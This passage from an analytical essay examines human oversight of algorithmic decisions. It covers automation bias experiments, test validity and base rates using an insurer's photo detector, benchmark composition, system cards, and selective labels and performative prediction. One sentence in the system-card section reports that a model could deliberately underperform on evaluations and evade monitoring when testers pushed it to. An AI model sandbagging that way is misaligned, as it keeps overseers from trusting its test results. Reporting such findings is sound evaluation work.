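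Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations chose candidates who defied stereotype up to 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result justifies further research but does not prove that the test works as a remedy.

### When people ignore good advice

People don't always defer to machines. *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) tested a replica of a military targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when relying on a human analyst than when relying on the AI system, especially if many civilians were at risk. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that more detailed information eliminated this gap and that the team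 found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study.

The study is important evidence because the participants had military experience and the replica was realistic. But people can distrust a machine more than a colleague and still check both poorly. The participants also weren't working through a long queue of targets during a war.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups.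 Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas this made little difference to the civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and the researchers surveyed them three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. The number of rounds suggests that this figure includes those in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it probably overstates their distrust.

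Hua and colleagues provide clearer evidence that people fail to use good advice. With the system's help, participants' average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system alone scored 92.3%. A participant who accepted every answer would have matched that score, so the average participant must have overruled many correct answers. The faces had disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants could not look again. Mueller and colleagues did let participants look again, and used a system that made no errors on the test. They told participants that its accuracy on similar faces was above 99.9%, but no participant did as well as the system.

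In these experiments, people relied on a tool more when they were unsure, the task was hard, or the options looked equally good. They resisted it more when they trusted their own answer, or when a mistake could kill civilians and the system gave few details. None of these conditions guarantees that the advice is right or wrong. Evidence of how well a tool has performed on the same task is a better guide, and the cadets did respond to a hint of such evidence.

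People and machines can be more accurate together if they judge separately. Hua and colleagues point to research in which statistically combining independent human and machine decisions was more accurate than either alone. Suppose an examiner misjudges 20% of face pairs, the software misjudges 8%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 75% of pairs and both be wrong on 1.6%, so about 2% of their shared answers will be wrong. The pairs they disagree on can go to another examiner.

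This benefit depends on the examiner not seeing the software's answer first, because an examiner's agreement adds much less evidence once they have seen it. The benefit is also smaller if the same lookalikes fool both the examiner and the software, which Mueller and colleagues say is likely.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and gives the example of London police officers who trusted face matches too much. The policies can then make matters worse by giving a doubtful tool legitimacy without making it safe. An agency justifies adopting the tool by promising that a human will catch its errors, and when the human fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

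The sheriff's office that runs the face search system followed this pattern when it responded to Dillon's lawsuit by blaming the officer who used the system's result. An experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), also supports the argument. People made pretrial decisions with and without a risk score, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

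Green proposes a review process rather than letting machines decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case democratically before the agency could adopt the tool.

The evidence against human oversight comes partly from tasks that gave people little chance to succeed. A volunteer who sees two faces for a few seconds has no information that the software lacks, whereas a detective can check an alibi. Researchers who design oversight systems therefore argue that better working conditions could make oversight effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and suitable intentions. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds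 on a claim may have the power to approve it but can't know much about it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors supervising an AI system, treats badly designed work as one way that oversight fails.

This reply is compatible with much of Green's argument, because even a well-designed procedure needs evidence that it works. The evidence for three common proposals is uneven.

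Asking people to decide before they see the output records their own judgement, but it doesn't stop them from changing a correct answer afterwards, as Hua's participants often did. That experiment had no group that saw the system's answer first, so it can't show how much the initial judgement helped. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti that favours designs which make users verify an output independently. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research on interfaces that prompt people to reflect before accepting advice, but argues that a careful reviewer is not enough if the person affected can't question the decision.

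Stewart and Kukucka suggest shuffling candidate lists and hiding scores, at least until the examiner has recorded a decision. Their finding about perceived likeness supports this, but they did not test it. Hiding scores permanently could do harm. Mueller and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only a verdict of "match" or "mismatch", but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. A score close to the threshold can show a reviewer that the software may be wrong, so it is probably better to reveal the score after the first judgement.

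If reviewers have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing with the tool is less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers also document their reasons for agreeing, and that a sample of agreements be audited. This would remove one incentive to agree, but a busy reviewer could paste the same sentence into every file. Support for the recommendation comes more from this reasoning about incentives than from experiments.

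In the Israeli experiment, more detailed explanations made people as willing to act on the AI's information as on a human's. This helps if the information is sound, but a detailed account of a wrong target might also make an officer more likely to approve it.

### When a description becomes a recommendation

An output can influence a decision without recommending one. A face match may lead a detective to check someone's alibi, but the alibi can still rule that person out. The match becomes a recommendation in practice when officers will seek an arrest unless somebody finds a reason not to, and nobody has the time, evidence or authority to find one.

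A police force could test whether officers treat a face match as a recommendation by giving them the same practice case with and without the match. If the match alone makes them apply for a warrant, they do. The force could then add a record placing the suspect in another city. Officers who still apply are letting the match outweigh evidence that should have stopped them. A low override rate would be harder to interpret, because reviewers also have little to reject when a tool is accurate.

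Two police forces could run the same software, with the same warning on every result, and only one would be using it to recommend decisions.

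## Does an accuracy test still hold when the output triggers a decision?

Both police forces could cite the same accuracy test when they bought the software, though it would support one force's use of a match much better than the other's. People who design school exams and psychological tests have worked on this problem for decades, because schools and employers keep using existing test scores in new ways.

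### Validity belongs to a use

Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test" but of what people take its scores to mean and the actions they base on that meaning, although people usually talk as if a test is either valid or not. Good general evidence about a score may not show that it is relevant or useful for a particular purpose, so someone may have to gather that evidence separately.

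Michael Kane wrote in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on it. Rejecting a use doesn't necessarily discredit the interpretation either. For example, a face match can be a fair measure of resemblance but a bad reason to arrest someone.

Evidence that a mathematics test places students in suitable courses, for example, doesn't show that a school should use the test to evaluate teachers, according to *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other bodies.

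Gregory Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, separates what a score means from whether anyone should use it for a given purpose, and objects to using the word "validity" for both. Strong evidence that a biology exam measures knowledge of the syllabus doesn't settle whether students should have to pass it to graduate, and evidence that this requirement keeps students in school doesn't show that the exam measures biology.

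This dispute is mostly about terminology, since Messick and Cizek both want evidence for how a test score is used as well as what it means. Cizek's version is more convenient for studying scope drift because it separates evidence that may still hold after a change of use from evidence that won't. He also describes an exception, in which a test's results revealed a fault in what it measured. In an experiment on packing golf balls, men did worse than women partly because the assembly line was too close for people with longer arms. The test was supposed to measure packing speed, but arm length affected the results.

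### One detector with two uses

Suppose an insurer buys software that detects altered photographs of damage. In the developer's test, it flagged 95% of altered photographs and wrongly flagged 2% of genuine ones. The insurer's fraud investigators use it on cases that already look suspicious, and when it flags a photograph, they ask the customer for the original file. Later the insurer runs it on every customer's photographs and automatically refuses to pay when the software flags one.

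A *validity argument* is the chain of claims and evidence that justifies using an output for a particular purpose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning, and first requires people to state specifically what they intend to infer from a score. More general inferences need more evidence. The table sets out the insurer's argument for each use.

| Link in the argument | Asking for the original file | Refusing to pay |
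|---|---|---|
| The software distinguished altered from genuine pictures in the test | Holds | Still holds |
| It works as well on the pictures it now receives | Holds if the test pictures resembled the investigators' cases | Unknown for ordinary customers |
| An altered picture means the customer is trying to cheat | Not needed, because the investigator checks | Needed, but untested |
| A flag makes alteration likely enough to justify the action | Holds | Breaks |
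| Someone catches the software's mistakes | An investigator compares the files | Breaks, because nobody looks |

The third link would be a problem even with a perfect detector. A customer might crop a photo to remove a child's face, or a phone might sharpen the photo automatically. If the software correctly detected either change, the insurer would refuse an honest customer.

### Why most flags can be wrong

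The fourth link depends on the base rate. Suppose that 10% of the pictures in the investigators' cases are altered, compared with 0.1% of the pictures from all customers. If *b* is the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is 0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*)). The table shows the results for 100,000 pictures from each source.

| | Suspicious cases | All customers |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | 10,000 | 100 |
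| Altered pictures flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Genuine pictures flagged | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 4.5% |
| Share of all pictures classified correctly | 97.7% | 98.0% |

The software's error rates are the same in both columns, but among all customers, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, as in the example of travel-pattern flags for drug smuggling.

The overall accuracy in the last row rises slightly, although more than 95% of the flags are now wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be more accurate still, at 99.9%. An insurer that monitored only overall accuracy could conclude that the move to all customers had gone well.

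### When is a flag strong enough to act on?

Whether 84% or 4.5% is good enough depends on what the insurer does next. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged picture is altered, *W* the cost of acting wrongly, and *M* the cost of wrongly failing to act. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. The insurer should act when the first is smaller:

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which means *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

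Here, though, the costs include harm to everyone affected.

Asking an honest customer for a file wastes a few minutes, while missing an altered picture may mean paying a forged claim. If missing the altered picture is 20 times as bad, the insurer should ask for the file whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Refusing an honest customer could leave a family unable to repair its home. If that is 20 times as bad as paying a forged claim, the insurer should refuse only when *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%.

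| Action | Probability needed | Suspicious cases (84%) | All customers (4.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the original file | 4.8% | Passes | Narrowly fails |
| Refuse to pay | 95.2% | Fails | Fails |

The detector passes only in its original use. One other use fails narrowly, but that shouldn't count for much, because the costs are rough guesses and a cost ratio of 1 to 25 would lower the bar to 3.8%. Refusing to pay fails by a wide margin when the detector is used on all customers. With these error rates, about 30% of the pictures would have to be altered before a flag alone could justify refusing to pay, and more than that if some people alter pictures innocently.

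The rule also depends on whose losses count. An insurer that considered only its own losses might treat a wrongful refusal as no worse than paying a forged claim. It would then set the threshold at 50% and refuse everyone flagged among the suspicious cases, including 1,800 customers with genuine pictures.

Further evidence can make an action acceptable. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both flag a picture, the probability that it was altered rises from 84% to 99.6% for suspicious cases and from 4.5% to 69% for all customers. But two detectors trained on similar pictures would probably share many mistakes, so the original file would be better evidence.

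The base rate and costs need evidence too. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that adding deployment base rates or costs to an AI benchmark's raw results puts them to a new use that the original validation doesn't cover. The calculation also assumes that acting on a correct flag prevents the loss, which is a separate causal question.

### What carries over from the first test

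The raw error rates carry over if the new inputs resemble the ones in the test. The insurer can reuse the 95% and 2% figures for all customers if they take photographs similar to the test images, with similar phones. If many customers send pictures through a messaging app that compresses images, and the developer tested no such pictures, the 2% figure may be badly wrong.

Other parts of the original evaluation don't carry over:

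- **The threshold.** A setting that suits a request for a file may be too loose for a refusal. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones. About 98.5% of flags in suspicious cases would then be correct, which clears the 95% bar, but the software would miss four altered pictures in ten. Among all customers, only about 38% of flags would be correct.
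- **The costs of error.** The developer may have chosen the original setting when a false alarm meant one extra email.
- **The effects on different groups.** An average of 2% could hide a false-alarm rate of 11% for the tenth of customers whose phones process pictures heavily and 1% for everyone else. If 10% of pictures in both groups are altered, 91% of flags would be correct for most customers but only 49% for those with the other phones. That difference is a nuisance when staff ask for a file, but much more serious when they refuse to pay.
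- **The performance of people and the tool together.** People may use the output badly, or fail to give the tool the information it needs.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Participants who used a language model identified relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out information or didn't follow good advice, and the models sometimes misinterpreted their messages.

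### Why two good test results may not add up

An insurer might try to fill the gap by testing the software and the reviewers separately, then combining the results. Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* why this can fail even if both tests are sound. The result of one test has to match the starting point of the next in five respects: the system, the cases, the working conditions, the outcome and the period.

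In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. These results don't show that the reviewed drafts are reliable. If the tool omitted a controlling case from 20% of them, and the lawyers' procedure didn't include searching for missing cases, a fifth of the final documents would contain a serious error that neither study measured.

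Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whose evaluation Reynolds cites, later found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Combining results can also fail when the two studies match in every respect. Suppose the insurer tests two detectors on the same pictures, and its reviewers catch 90% of all the false alarms. The cruder detector produces five times as many false alarms as the better one, and reviewers catch 98% of them because they are obvious. They catch only 50% of the better detector's false alarms. An insurer that buys the better detector and relies on the 90% average would expect 180 of its 1,800 false alarms to get past the reviewers, but 900 would. The average is correct for the two detectors combined, but most of the false alarms behind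 it came from the cruder one.

The most direct solution is to test the whole procedure as the insurer will use it. Staff could process a sample of cases whose true answers are known, and the insurer could count how many honest customers they refuse. Reynolds calls this "replacement", because the new study bypasses the original benchmark instead of extending it. The study can support one use without showing that the software works elsewhere. It can be expensive when the thing being detected is rare, because the sample must be large. A random sample of 100,000 pictures from ordinary customers would contain only about 100 altered ones.

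### When component tests can be reused

Safety engineers have good reason to resist retesting everything, because a car has many parts and testing would be too expensive if every software update invalidated all earlier evidence. They can instead attach a *contract* to each part, listing the assumed operating conditions and the performance guaranteed under them.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simplified emergency braking system that estimates the distance to the car ahead from three sensors. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the middle of the three readings, so its estimate must be accurate whenever any two sensors are. If the radar's and the laser's conditions both hold, engineers can prove that the estimate is accurate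 without testing the camera.

Engineers can then concentrate their simulations on the remaining conditions, such as snow. This gave Vin and colleagues a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. If a supplier later changes one part, engineers need to retest only that part, provided it still meets its contract.

Separate results for different conditions are much more useful for this than a single average. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a machine-learning component's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate its reliability in each. They then weight these estimates by how often each situation occurs. Suppose the photo detector wrongly flags 1% of pictures taken in daylight and 6% of those taken at night. If 80% of pictures are taken in daylight, the overall rate is 2%. If the insurer starts using the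 detector for storm damage and 80% of the pictures are taken at night, it can calculate the new rate, 5%, without testing the software again.

The method also measures uncertainty separately for each situation. For a simple pass-or-fail result, the uncertainty score is typically 2 / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of observations in that situation. It is 20% after eight observations and 1% after 198. A developer with thousands of daylight pictures and eight from night would therefore still have a score of 20% for night. But Herd and colleagues tested the method on one component at a time and left combining several for later work.

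Arguments and evidence about separate components are hard to combine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on AI agents, finds that engineers can reuse arguments about individual modules but still have to check whether the modules are compatible in each new combination. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), turning evidence about components into claims about a whole system is an unsolved scientific problem. The paper calls for evidence from deployment to reveal when earlier assumptions no longer hold.

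Reusing a guarantee works best when someone can check its assumptions in the new setting, and when it covers the same quantity the next step needs. A braking system can use a guarantee that a distance is accurate to within a metre, but a guarantee that a picture is altered is less useful to an insurer that needs to know whether a customer is lying. People are also hard to treat as components with fixed guarantees, because a reviewer who catches most mistakes today may catch fewer once the software becomes more accurate.

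The insurer can therefore reuse the photo detector's error rates if the developer recorded the kinds of phone, lighting and image compression in the test. It would still need new evidence about the base rate, customers' reasons for altering pictures, and what its reviewers do with flags. Recording assumptions can save a lot of testing, but a test of detection still doesn't show whether the insurer should refuse a claim.

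### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a *validity case* for AI systems that materially affect people's rights or opportunities. An institution would state the exact claim behind a decision, show that its data support the claim, explain why that evidence applies to the people and setting involved, and identify what could undermine the claim. It would also limit how far staff may rely on the output and name who must respond when someone challenges a decision.

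The limits would be specific. For example, a model shown to be able to draft messages for a clinician to review would not be allowed, on that basis, to advise patients by itself. Mukundan and colleagues also want these limits built into interfaces and staff procedures, because people may never see a restriction that appears only in technical documentation.

The document would list changes that require revalidation, such as a new model, patient population or workflow. It would also name who can suspend the system and explain how the institution would reconsider past decisions. The insurer would have to revalidate its detector after extending its use from suspicious cases to all customers, and again after issuing refusals instead of requesting files. Neither change alters the software, so a rule that required revalidation only after software updates would not cover them.

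An assessor could reach one of four findings:

1. The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
2. The claim is meaningful but lacks evidence, so the institution must gather more, narrow the use or stop relying on the output.
3. The evidence supports a limited use, so the institution may use the system only in that way.
4. The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, so the institution must suspend the affected use and look again at past decisions.

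Mukundan and colleagues describe a hypothetical employer that wants to use a model to reject applicants automatically. The model predicts whether an applicant will stay for a year. It did well on past employees, and managers call people with low scores lazy. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about laziness, because people also leave jobs for other reasons, such as bad working conditions. The employer could not start rejecting applicants automatically until there was evidence that the model works on all applicants, including the kinds of people the employer used to turn away, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

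An assessor could sometimes reach a decision despite missing information, by checking whether the same action is justified under every credible possibility. Suppose the insurer knows only that between 0.2% and 20% of its pictures are altered. With the earlier costs and error rates, asking for the original file is worthwhile across that whole range and refusing to pay on a flag alone is never justified, so the insurer could decide on both without finding the exact base rate.

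The validity case is still a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues say its effectiveness needs testing. An institution could fill in every part of the form with weak evidence, and assessors might disagree about how much is enough. The proposal deliberately sets no universal accuracy standard. That is sensible because the required probability depends so much on the action, but it means the assessment relies heavily on the assessor's judgement and independence.

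### What does a system card test?

A photo detector at least has a defined task, whereas a general-purpose language model can summarise a CV and then recommend rejecting the applicant without any change to the software. Developers publish *system cards* that describe how they tested such models before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports gains in coding, computer use, long knowledge-work tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. Its summary of the tests begins with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks from advanced models. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

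These headline findings concern general abilities and risks, so they would help someone decide whether the model is capable enough for a task or likely to act against its developer's intentions. They don't show how often Opus 5 would recommend rejecting a suitable applicant, whether those mistakes would affect one group more than others, or how often a recruiter would notice them. An employer therefore can't use these findings as evidence that its rejections are sound.

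The same limit applies to capability tests generally. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) set out what such a test should record, including the model version, its settings and tools, the test data and how evaluators judged the answers. They explicitly exclude measurements of a system's effects after deployment, which they treat as a different kind of evaluation. Such records would still help a deployer check whether a test used the same model version and tools as the deployed system.

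With language models, unlike the photo detector, evaluators also can't assume that the tool behaves the same way in a test as in use, even when the task is identical. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model does so in ordinary tests.

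A developer could test recommendations about people directly by giving a model thousands of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age, and publishing how often the recommendation changes. Employers could reuse that result if they ran the same model with similar instructions. They would still have to find out how many of their own applicants are suitable, how much harm a wrongful rejection does, and whether their recruiters ever overrule the model.

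## Why does a good prediction not show that the recommended action is right?

The cost calculation for the photo detector assumed that refusing to pay a forged claim prevents a loss, which is true almost by definition. Much of the software in the earlier cases instead forecasts an event, such as a new crime, a poor hire or the end of a patient's need for care. Acting on a forecast may prevent the event, make no difference or help cause it. An accuracy test compares forecasts with what happened, so it can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

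### Risk and effect

Let *X* be the recorded facts about a person and *Y* an outcome, such as weeks out of work. Write *Y*(0) for the outcome if nobody steps in and *Y*(1) for the outcome if somebody does. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish two quantities:

- The *risk*, E[*Y*(0) | *X*], is the average outcome for people with the same recorded facts if nobody acts.
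- The *effect*, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], is the average difference that acting makes for them.

Each person either gets the help or doesn't, so *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) never both appear in the records. Suppose an employment office has a training course with few places and two kinds of jobseeker:

| | Weeks out of work without the course | Weeks with the course | Weeks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers from a closed factory | 40 | 39 | 1 |
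| Recent school leavers | 20 | 12 | 8 |

A model's forecasts of 40 and 20 weeks without the course are exactly right, but an office that gives places to the people with the longest forecasts will send those the course helps least.

American unemployment offices have scored claimants by how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues recount a 2003 study by Black and co-authors, whose model forecast better than those in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Liu and colleagues accept that an office may still put the worst-off first on moral grounds, but they want it to state that reason openly.

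A forecast is sometimes nearly enough to choose an action. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't change the weather and its effect is obvious. But a doctor choosing a drug needs to know what the drug will do for the patient, which a forecast of the untreated illness doesn't provide. Los Angeles County's homelessness programme may be close to the umbrella case. If a large cash payment keeps almost anyone housed, most of the difficulty is in finding the people who would otherwise become homeless.

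### The median forecast as a cut-off

Suppose an insurer stops paying on the day a length-of-stay forecast predicts, which UnitedHealth denies doing. Nineteen patients have the same diagnosis, age and living situation. One needs 8 days in a nursing facility, another needs 9, and so on up to 26. The software forecasts the median, 17 days.

Nine of the 19 patients need more than 17 days, so they lose their cover one to nine days early, five on average. Better software can't fix this unless it can tell the patients apart, because 17 is already the correct median. The median also doesn't show what an extra day would do for the patient who needs 26.

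The forecast will look more accurate in the insurer's records after the change. If the nine patients can't pay for themselves, they now leave on day 17, and their recorded stays match the forecast exactly. The average gap between forecast and recorded stay falls from 4.7 days to 2.4, although nobody has recovered any faster.

Retraining can make things worse. If the developer forecasts the average instead of the median, the first forecast is also 17 days. After the insurer cuts off the longer stays, the average recorded stay is 14.6 days. If that becomes the new cut-off, the next average is 13.3 days, and further rounds bring it toward 8, the shortest stay anyone needed.

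Even the first forecast has this problem if earlier cut-offs shortened some of the stays in its database. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of a forecast that depends on past practice. An algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, because hospitals had more often put them in intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the forecast to decide who could do without intensive care would withdraw the care that had made the forecast accurate.

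### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court can record whether a released defendant returned for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have. An employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and police don't learn what was in the bags they didn't search. Past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases, a problem researchers call *selective labels* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

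Suppose 200 defendants look identical in the court's database. The judge releases 100 of them, mostly those who came with a relative or an employer to vouch for them, and ten of the 100 miss their trial. The database doesn't mention relatives or employers, so a model trained on it predicts a 10% risk for all 200. If 30 of the detained defendants would have missed their trial, releasing everyone would lead to 40 missed trials, or 20%, double the forecast. A test on past releases would not reveal the error, because most of those defendants also had someone to vouch for them.

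Without further assumptions, the true rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 5%, if every detained defendant would have returned, to 55%, if none would. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers this situation, where a judge knows more than the database contains, and it too can give only a range for some purposes. Statisticians can narrow the range if similar defendants sometimes get different decisions. But if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, the data contain nothing about how such people behave when released.

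### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative*. In one of their examples, a bank charges a borrower more because it expects a default, which makes the loan harder to repay.

Suppose borrowers of a certain kind default 10% of the time at a low interest rate and 25% of the time at a high one. If the bank forecasts 10%, it charges the low rate and 10% default. If it forecasts 25%, it charges the high rate and 25% default. Both forecasts come true, so checking them against later defaults can't show which policy is better for the bank or the borrowers. Retraining doesn't help, since each forecast fits the data that its use produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

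A forecast can be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and still be bad to act on. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a calibrated model can have the worst expected error once its effects on the outcome are counted. For instance, if acting on a 50% forecast makes a predictable event equally likely to happen or not, the forecast is perfectly calibrated but almost useless.

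Inspections and police patrols have a related problem, because inspectors and police find more violations where they look more often. Suppose two districts have the same number of restaurants, and in each district one restaurant in five breaks the hygiene rules. A city makes 100 inspections a month and happens to start with 60 in district A. Software then forecasts that inspectors will find the most violations in district A, and the city makes 80 of the next 100 inspections there.

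| | Inspections in A | Inspections in B | Violations found in A | Violations found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 60 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Second month | 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The forecast was right, and A's share of the recorded violations has risen from 60% to 80%, although the districts are equally clean. An analyst could discover that they are equally clean by dividing violations by inspections, which gives 20% in each. That check works only while inspectors still visit B and choose restaurants the same way in both districts. The check is often harder with police records, because officers may log the offences they find but not every person they watched.

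### "Against Predictive Optimization"

Wang and colleagues turn these problems into a general argument. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. Face search falls outside the definition because it doesn't predict the future, while COMPAS and HireVue's assessments fall inside it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

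1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. A system that fails to live up to those claims has no legitimate authority over people.
2. Seven shortcomings undermine the claims.
3. The shortcomings come from steps that every such system involves, such as choosing what to predict and collecting past data. Engineers can't remove them without losing what made the approach attractive.
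4. Eight important systems, which Wang and colleagues chose from 47 examples, show evidence of all seven shortcomings.
5. People should therefore presume that a new system of this kind is illegitimate, and its developer should have to prove otherwise.

First, predicting a risk does not show how an action would change it. Second, developers predict what they can measure, such as arrests, when they care about something else, such as crime. Third, the training data rarely match the place where the tool is used. One pretrial risk tool was trained on 1.5 million cases, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there detain too many people.

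The fourth is that people's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS could draw on 137 facts about a defendant, yet a simple formula using two of them did about as well. The others are unequal error rates between groups, the difficulty of contesting a decision, and people's efforts to game the score, such as by stuffing a CV with keywords.

The third premise is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues accept that developers could measure the effects of decisions and use simpler models that people can challenge, but they reply that this takes more data, time and staff, so the system is no longer the cheap, ready-made product its buyers wanted. That is a good argument against the sales pitch, but it doesn't rule out a slower, more expensive system that works.

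The evidence for the fourth premise is uneven. Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven shortcomings, and in 34 of the 56 cases they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. They attribute this partly to developers' secrecy. Their conclusion is milder than the title suggests, since it shifts the burden of proof without banning anything. They are also much less troubled by low-stakes uses, such as choosing who sees a travel advertisement.

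*Against Predictive Optimization* also claims to have found no real problem in which prediction alone identifies the best action. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors had proposed one in 2015. They suggested using predicted deaths to decide who should have a hip or knee replacement, because a patient who dies within a year gains little from the operation. By their own figures, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to others would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, nearly four for each futile operation. The calculation also assumes that patients with the same risk of death would benefit equally. But *Against Predictive Optimization* probably overstated its claim, because all four of its authors later joined Liu and colleagues' paper, which treats homelessness prevention as a case where prediction may be enough.

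### Do human decisions have the same flaws?

Most of the seven shortcomings also apply to people. A judge deciding bail also makes a prediction, learns only what happens to the defendants who go free, and may never explain the decision well enough for anyone to contest it. Rejecting an algorithm because of these flaws could leave a worse decision-maker in place.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested this with bail decisions in New York City. To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to detain, then compare the remaining 80 with the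 80 whom the strict judges released. All of these defendants were actually released and their later behaviour is on record, so nobody has to guess how a detained person would have behaved.

In a wider simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. Unlike the comparison of judges, the simulation relied on estimates of how some detained defendants would have behaved if released.

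The result is strong partly because bail resembles the umbrella case. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date by fleeing, so the risk of that outcome is almost exactly the risk that detention would remove. But detention can also make someone lose a job or a home, and those losses may lead to crime later. A forecast of missed court dates leaves out these effects, so it can help a court decide whom to detain first, but it doesn't settle how many people to detain.

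Judges don't seem to correct an algorithm's mistakes very well either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. This undermines the assumption that human discretion will repair a flawed score. But it doesn't show that the score identifies who would benefit from a given action, because the comparison still concerns the accuracy of bail decisions. The case for an algorithm therefore depends on the action as well as the alternative, and it is stronger for detaining people who would flee than for sending jobseekers on a course.

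### How to test a recommendation

To learn whether a recommendation helps, researchers need similar cases in which people did and didn't receive it. Three designs can provide them.

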